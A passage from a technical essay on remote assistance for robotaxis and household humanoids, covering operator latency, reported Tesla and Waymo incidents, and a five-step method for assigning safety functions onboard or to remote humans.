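The 2 mph rule means operators start from a stable state, or very close to one. Once the car moves, it is no longer in that state, and the operator's time to react depends on its speed. The table assumes that an obstacle becomes visible 3 metres ahead and that the car brakes at 5 m/s². The second column uses the best-case delay of 0.55 seconds.

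| Speed | Distance before a remote command arrives | Braking distance | Time left before braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 3.3 s |
| 5 mph | 1.2 m | 0.5 m | 1.1 s |
| 10 mph | 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 0.2 s |

At 2 mph, even a fairly slow operator could stop in time. At 10 mph, an alert operator would hit the obstacle unless it became visible at least 4.5 metres away. The cap therefore limits the damage but does not guarantee that a remote operator can avoid a collision.

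Tesla has reported three crashes under remote control, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025, an operator drove a stuck car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel, so a person with no network delay did not prevent these collisions either.

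The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, when an operator getting a car out of a dead-end road hit a tree stump at 2 mph. The stump was hidden, so the operator had no useful warning, even at that speed. The low speed kept the damage minor, since a car at 2 mph has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 10 mph.

Electrek also points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports contain only crashes. Calculating how often interventions end in a crash would require the total number of interventions, which Tesla does not publish.

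### The school bus in Austin

Wrong advice from a remote human can take a robot out of its stable state.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers had to stop and stay stopped. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary record, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Four other cars had driven past the bus by the time an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past too, with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

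While the car was waiting, a slow answer would have done little harm. Once it moved, a child could have stepped out in front of it with perhaps a second's warning. At 15 mph, for example, the car would travel 3.7 metres before even a best-case remote command arrived. The agent's answer had created a hazard they could no longer remove in time, so only the car's own sensors and brakes could have protected the child.

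The NTSB reports that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. A remote agent acted after the collision, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb.

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and asks whether the agent had received outdated information. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds seems unlikely to explain the agent's wrong answer, because the bus was already showing its signals when the car stopped. The preliminary record gives no reason for the error.

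The companies' promise is more convincing when an agent suggests a path, because the car can compare the path with what its sensors detect. Waymo's letter mentions a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But in Austin, the car asked about a fact, presumably because its own interpretation of the signals was uncertain, so it had a weak basis for rejecting the answer.

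One remedy would be to require more evidence for an answer that sets the car moving than for one that keeps it still, because a mistaken "No" could have killed a child, while a mistaken "Yes" would have made the Waymo car wait briefly. The car could send the question to a second agent before moving off. If each agent were wrong once in 1,000 answers and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in a million. The benefit would be smaller in practice because a poor camera view could mislead both.

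Waymo's cars have also made this mistake without any human advice. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that some cars stopped for a school bus and then set off too early because their software had determined that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo said that the sensors for detecting people still worked as the cars drove past and that no collisions occurred.

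Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, about two months before the Austin case. But most of the violations regulators are now examining happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

### How often people intervene

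The senator's other main objection is that all seven companies refused to reveal how often remote staff help their vehicles. His office wants the figure mainly because it would show how autonomous the vehicles are. The figure also matters for safety, because even a small error rate can produce many errors if staff help often.

Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. If an agent's answer affected what a car does once every 1,000 miles, and one answer in 1,000 were wrong, there would be four wrong answers a week. If an answer affected the car once every 100 miles, there would be 40. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the real number.

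Waymo argues that the number of requests is a weak measure of its cars' performance, because the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair reason not to judge the company on requests alone. But the senator also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo treated both that proportion and the number of requests as confidential. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for a bill that would include reporting requirements.

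### Too many requests at once

A stable state can also become harmful if the wait for a human is long enough. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but their requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion.

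If 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, they can answer 210 requests a minute. If 300 requests arrive every minute for ten minutes, a backlog of 900 builds up, and the last car in the queue waits more than four minutes.

The autonomous-driving expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. He called the disruption an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A safely stopped car can still delay an ambulance. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

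Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since begun giving the cars more information about power cuts so they can make more decisions themselves. Household robots could cause a similar rush of requests if an internet outage ended and thousands of them reconnected at once. A robot that expects to wait for a response should therefore move out of the hallway first, in case somebody needs to get past in an emergency.

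### Where a humanoid can wait

A humanoid has to keep balancing while it waits, so Aurora's rule about unanswered requests would be much harder for it to meet. Its stable state also depends on where it is and what it is holding:

| Where the robot gets stuck | What limits the wait | What it should do first |
|---|---|---|
| On a level floor | Battery charge, balance faults | Sit down or return to its charger |
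| Halfway up the stairs | The same, with a much worse fall | Reach a landing |
| Holding a heavy pan | Hot motors, a slipping grip | Put the pan down |
| Helping someone out of a chair | The person's strength | Lower the person back down |

Stairs are difficult because the robot cannot easily sit down and has very few places to put a foot if somebody bumps into it. Suppose a flight has 14 steps and the robot takes one second for each. If it can walk both up and down, it is never more than about seven seconds from the nearest end of the stairs. If it can only walk up, it could be almost 14 seconds from the top, and if a toy blocks the way, it cannot get off the stairs until somebody moves the toy.

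Holding a load also limits how long the robot can wait for an answer. If the robot holds the 4.5-kilogram pan of water 0.4 metres in front of its shoulders, the shoulder joints must supply about 18 newton-metres of torque in total, plus the torque needed to hold up the arms. Unless the joints have brakes, the motors must supply this torque continuously, so they heat up even though nothing is moving. The robot can avoid this by putting the pan on the nearest worktop before it asks its question.

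Helping a person out of a chair is the hardest case. Partway through, the person may be half-standing and relying on the robot's arms, so the robot can neither let go nor wait. If it cannot continue, it must be able to lower them back into the chair without remote help, and it should not start unless it can do this.

Tesla's low starting speed would also help a humanoid less than it helps a car, because a humanoid walking at 2 mph may have to finish a step before it can stop.

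The best time for a robot to ask for help is before it starts a part of the task where it cannot wait safely. Before climbing stairs, for example, it could send an operator pictures of the whole flight and stand clear until the operator replies. Somebody may still drop a toy on the stairs after the operator replies, so the robot also needs to be able to turn back by itself.

### Preventing a fast failure in advance

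A remote human can also prevent fast failures before a task begins by refusing the task, lowering the robot's speed or clearing people out of its way.

Waymo recalled driverless cars because their software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road, according to NHTSA. A car could then lose control, leaving a remote person little chance to help. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026.

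Regulators can also impose restrictions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo then temporarily restricted its freeway driving in other markets too. Such restrictions prevent many trips that would have been safe, but they don't depend on anyone noticing a construction zone in time.

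A restriction can also apply only at certain hours. A letter citing 19 school bus incidents had asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. If the cars were off the road at those times, an agent's wrong answer could not send one past a bus carrying children.

A remote operator could lower the speed limit of a household robot before it carries a pot of boiling soup. If the robot brakes at a gentle 1 m/s² to avoid spilling the soup, it needs 50 cm to stop from 1 m/s but only about 3 cm from 0.25 m/s. The limit still applies if the operator disconnects, as long as the robot enforces it onboard.

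Clearing an area is harder from a distance because the information soon goes out of date. An operator might see that the kitchen is empty and tell the robot to go ahead, but a child running at 2 m/s could reach the robot from an open door 4 metres away in two seconds, possibly before the operator's message arrives. The operator can ask somebody at home to shut the door before the robot lifts the pot. The robot then has to use its own sensors to check that the door stays shut.

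## Deciding which safety functions must be onboard

A slipping pan clearly needs an onboard response, while a robot that cannot find the right drawer can wait for a person. Many cases are less obvious because several kinds of protection could help. The five-step procedure below extends the time test to those cases. It is a synthesis that no robot standard prescribes, but designers of crewless ships and chemical plants already use something similar.

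In *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021), a ship's operator may leave the controls only if the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself is longer than the maximum time the operator could need to reach the controls and understand the situation. As rough guides, the paper allows 20 minutes for a sleeping crew to do this and one minute for a crew that is awake but busy.

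### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the harm.
2. Find the shortest credible time-to-harm.
3. Find the worst-case response time of every possible protector. This can be a design limit such as a lid, an onboard function, an off-board function, a nearby person or a remote human.
4. Discard the protectors that are too slow.
5. Weigh the severity of the harm against how often the remaining protectors fail.

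If a robot loses its grip on a pot and hot water scalds a child, the harm is the scald, not the failed grip. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) follows ISO 12100 in separating three stages: the hazard, the situation that exposes someone to it, and the harm. Considering each stage helps designers find more ways to protect the child, such as letting the water cool, shutting the kitchen door or making the robot better at catching the pot. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) recommends also recording what triggers each hazard and which signals reveal it.

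Chemical engineers have a simple formula for the second step, which Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, use for temperatures, pressures and liquid levels:

*time available = (dangerous value − alarm value) / rate of change*

For a robot, the value might be a distance. If a child is 3 metres away and the gap closes at 2.5 m/s, 1.2 seconds remain before contact. The formula assumes a steady rate, so Akintoye and Harrow check its results in a simulation. A robot speeds up as it slips or falls, which makes simulations and physical tests even more important for robots.

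What counts as "credible" depends on the number of robots. If 10,000 robots each make two hot-drink deliveries a day, an accident that happens once in a million deliveries will happen about every 50 days.

The fourth step needs a time margin when a person has to respond. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, advise giving a plant operator at most half the available time to respond, and say that half should be more than 5 minutes for an operator in a control room. Akintoye and Harrow cite a stricter guideline of 20 to 30 minutes. All three faults they studied in a column that separates chemicals developed much faster than this, and they ruled out an operator's response to an alarm as a safety layer.

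Pressing stop is simpler than diagnosing a fault in a chemical plant, so requiring a minimum of several minutes for the operator to respond would be too strict for robots. It still seems sensible to rely on a remote operator only if they can respond within half the time available. An operator who may need 10 seconds would then be relied on only for failures that leave at least 20 seconds to respond.

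The fifth step is necessary because a fast protector can still fail. Bridges and colleagues assume by default that a human response fails one time in ten, provided there are at least 15 minutes to respond, clear instructions, a task for one person and feedback on whether the action worked. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies assume no risk reduction from alarms that people must respond to, while others assume a hundredfold reduction.

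Suppose a robot carries hot water twice a day, the pot slips on one trip in 100, and the grip reflex misses one slip in 20. The robot will drop the pot about once every 2.7 years. If a locking lid also keeps the water in on 99 of 100 drops, a spill happens about once every 270 years. This assumes that the grip and lid fail independently, but if the robot has to lock the lid itself, a faulty hand may both leave it unlocked and drop the pot.

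If no protector passes the fourth step, or the remaining ones fail too often for such a severe harm, designers have to change the task or prohibit it.

### Ten functions and their places

The table applies the procedure to a household humanoid. The times come from the earlier sections, and some are averages or laboratory results, so a manufacturer would have to replace them with worst-case times for its own robot.

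| Function | Time scale | Main place | What others can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip correction | 0.06 to 0.2 s for many slips | Onboard | Design limits: lids and non-slip handles |
| Balance | A few tenths of a second | Onboard | Remote human: an easier route or slower pace |
| Protective fall | 0.4 to 1.2 s of warning on average | Onboard | Design limits: padding and distance from people |
| Contact detection | 4 to 18 ms to the first peak, 0.5 s for a squeeze | Design limits for the peak, onboard for the release | Remote human: advice if the robot has stopped but cannot free someone |
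| Person detection | About a second, depending on distance | Onboard | Off-board automatic: warnings from around corners |
| Force and speed limits | Already in place before contact | Design limits | Remote human: lower limits for a risky task |
| Controlled stop | 0.3 to 1 s to stand still | Onboard | Anyone: a request to stop |
| Loss-of-link response | Under a second while moving | Onboard | Nearby person: help after the robot has stopped |
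| Task approval | Minutes, if the robot has not started | Remote human or nearby person | Onboard: refusal of prohibited tasks |
| Recovery from being stuck | Minutes or longer in a stable state | Remote human | Nearby person: moving an obstacle |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar division. Balance, braking, force control and collision response need predictable timing on the robot, while high-level reasoning can tolerate a variable delay.

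Design limits can support onboard functions that lose power. The EU's machinery regulation, on EUR-Lex (2026), requires lifting machinery to keep loads from falling freely when the power fails. A robot hand could meet the same requirement with a mechanism that stays closed without electricity. (It would then need another way to release a trapped finger.)

Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, recommend a speed of at most 0.5 m/s near people. They also require the robot to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 ms. A signal that takes 150 ms to cross a network in one direction is too slow to be part of that control loop.

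The robot's response to a lost link has to be onboard because the robot can no longer receive instructions. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) recommends giving every command an expiry time, after which the robot starts a preset fallback on its own. The right fallback depends on what the robot is doing.

In the table, off-board functions add protection but are never the main safeguard, because the robot must remain safe if the building's network fails. A nearby person also has only a supporting role in the rows for fast failures, because they may be looking at their phone.

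### Hot water and a child

Suppose a humanoid carries an open pot of freshly boiled water 4 metres across a kitchen at 0.5 m/s while a four-year-old plays nearby. NEO would refuse this task under 1X's rule against hot objects. A manufacturer that wants to allow it has to deal with at least four things that can go wrong.

If a pot slips in the robot's grip while friction still carries half the weight, the handle slides 2 cm in 90 ms. A fast onboard reflex takes roughly 75 ms, which is barely quick enough. The water may escape even sooner, because a pot 20 cm wide and filled to 3 cm below the rim spills once it tips by about 17 degrees, so the pot also needs a locking lid. A remote operator is far too slow to catch the pot but could check the lid before the robot picks the pot up.

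When a robot carrying a pot of boiling water stumbles on a toy, its balance controller has a few tenths of a second to place a foot. If that fails, the robot has to fall as safely as it can, but a controller that learned to fall with empty hands has not learned where to put the pot. A lid on the pot also helps, and any child nearby should stay further away than the robot is tall. A remote human could spot the toy before the robot trips and ask somebody to move it.

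Suppose the child runs towards the robot at 2 m/s and the robot needs one second to come to a stable stand. If we use the separation formula from the section on collisions, with the same 0.2 metres of allowances, an onboard function that reacts in 0.1 seconds needs 2.7 metres of separation. An alert remote operator needs 3.8 metres, which is almost the whole kitchen, and an operator who takes 5 seconds needs 15 metres.

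Person detection and the stop therefore have to be onboard. Even if the robot stops, the child may keep running and hit it, and a sudden stop can spill the water. If the pot has no lid, steady braking at about 2.9 m/s² brings the water to the rim, and sloshing could roughly halve that limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an immediate stop may be unsafe when a robot is holding something hot, and suggests retreating or putting the object down instead. Here the robot should brake gently and put the pot on the nearest worktop, out of the child's reach.

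If the child appears in a doorway only 1 metre away, the gap closes in 0.4 seconds and even the onboard function is too slow. A camera in the hall could give an earlier warning, but it is simpler for an adult to shut the door or take the child's hand before the robot sets off. If nobody can do either, the robot should leave the pot where it is.

An adult tells a robot to "give her the water" when the water is boiling and "her" could mean either of two people, one of them a child. If the pot is still on the worktop, the robot can wait for minutes, and the water gets less dangerous as it cools. It should ask the adult first, then a remote human if the adult does not answer. If the doubt arises while the robot is carrying the pot, it should put the pot down before asking. It should refuse if told to hand boiling water to the child.

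### Better prediction

A better predictor lengthens the time-to-harm by finding an earlier sign of failure. Warnings will probably get longer as predictors improve, but they may still be too short for a remote human to act. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety emphasises avoiding collisions.

However, the longest average warning of a fall in the table is 1.2 seconds, and an operator who may need 10 seconds should have 20. Meng and colleagues found that longer warnings also tend to bring more false alarms. And no system can predict 20 seconds in advance that a child will run.

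A robot can recognise some conditions, such as a wet floor or a toy on its route, early enough for a remote human to help. That help is already part of task approval, so prediction lets the human handle more situations through task approval, but the fast functions must still stay onboard. An extra half-second of warning is most useful to the robot, which may have time to take a step instead of falling.

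### Slower movement

Slower movement changes the table more. If a robot closes a drawer at 1 cm/s and the drawer has 20 cm left to travel, a remote operator has 20 seconds to notice a child's fingers in the gap. This hazard could move from the onboard column to the remote one if somebody is watching and the child does not reach in at the last moment.

But slower movement gives no extra time to catch a dropped pot, keep a standing robot from toppling, or soften a blow that has already landed. It also doesn't slow the child, who still runs at 2 m/s.

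Moving slowly also prolongs the hazard. At 0.5 m/s, the robot carries the pot across the kitchen in 8 seconds, but at 0.05 m/s it takes 80. If a child runs into the kitchen once every ten minutes on average, the chance that this happens during the trip rises from about 1% to 12%. Carrying a covered pot at moderate speed is probably safer than carrying an open one very slowly.

Giving the robot a stable wheeled base would change more rows of the table than slowing it down would. Balance and protective falls would matter much less, but the robot could not use stairs.

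### Onboard failures and needless stops

Onboard protection can fail without anyone noticing. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) tested a system with two redundant computers. The system detected a frozen AI chip in about 2 ms but took 2 seconds to detect a faulty sensor, because the developers had set a long threshold to filter out brief noise. In 2 seconds, a child could run the length of a kitchen. Restarting a computer after a severe fault took about 40 seconds, while the other kept working.

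These failures are a good reason to add redundant sensors and design limits, but not to assign the fast functions to a remote human. A grip reflex that misses one slip in 20 still prevents 19 drops that a remote operator would be too late to prevent.

Needless stops are harder to dismiss. Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how often their Siemens cell stops without a reason. Each stop carries some risk when a humanoid is holding a full pot. A gentler stop can make a false alarm less dangerous. In the simulations for *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, when the following driver took 1.5 seconds to react, 27% to 47% of cases ended in a collision if the remotely driven car braked hard, compared with 6% to 7% if it braked half as hard. But gentler braking takes longer, so the robot has to start braking earlier.

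People are good at recognising false alarms, which is one of the main reasons Bridges and colleagues want to keep them involved. A robot cannot wait for a person to confirm an alarm before braking, but a person can decide when the robot restarts. In the Siemens cell, the robot stays stopped until a person acknowledges the stop. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published* explains that the EU's rules for autonomous mobile machinery similarly allow a supervisor to receive alerts and stop or restart the machine.

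Because of this objection, the table needs an eleventh function, restarting after a protective stop. The restart should be left to a nearby person, or to a remote human who can see enough of the room to know it is clear.

### Dangers that only a person notices

A remote human may notice dangers that the robot's software misses, such as a crack in the pot's handle or a child climbing onto a chair beside the hob. The procedure allows for this in its fourth step, which discards an onboard function that cannot respond because the robot cannot detect the danger. A remote human who can see the danger and has half a minute to act may then be the only protection left.

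This gives remote humans a larger role in handling dangers that develop slowly and are hard to interpret. They should also be able to request a stop at any time, which the robot carries out without losing its balance. But designers cannot count on that request unless somebody is watching, and even someone who is watching may miss the danger.

The person also has to be independent of the mistake. Bridges and colleagues advise against relying on operators to correct their own errors, because the tiredness or distraction that caused an error may persist. An Expert who is remotely controlling the arm that holds the pot therefore does not count as a second protector. A colleague watching the same video might count, if the danger is visible in it.

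Over time, onboard systems could handle some of these dangers. If operators keep stopping robots because of cracked handles, the manufacturer can train the robots to check for cracks before lifting a pot.
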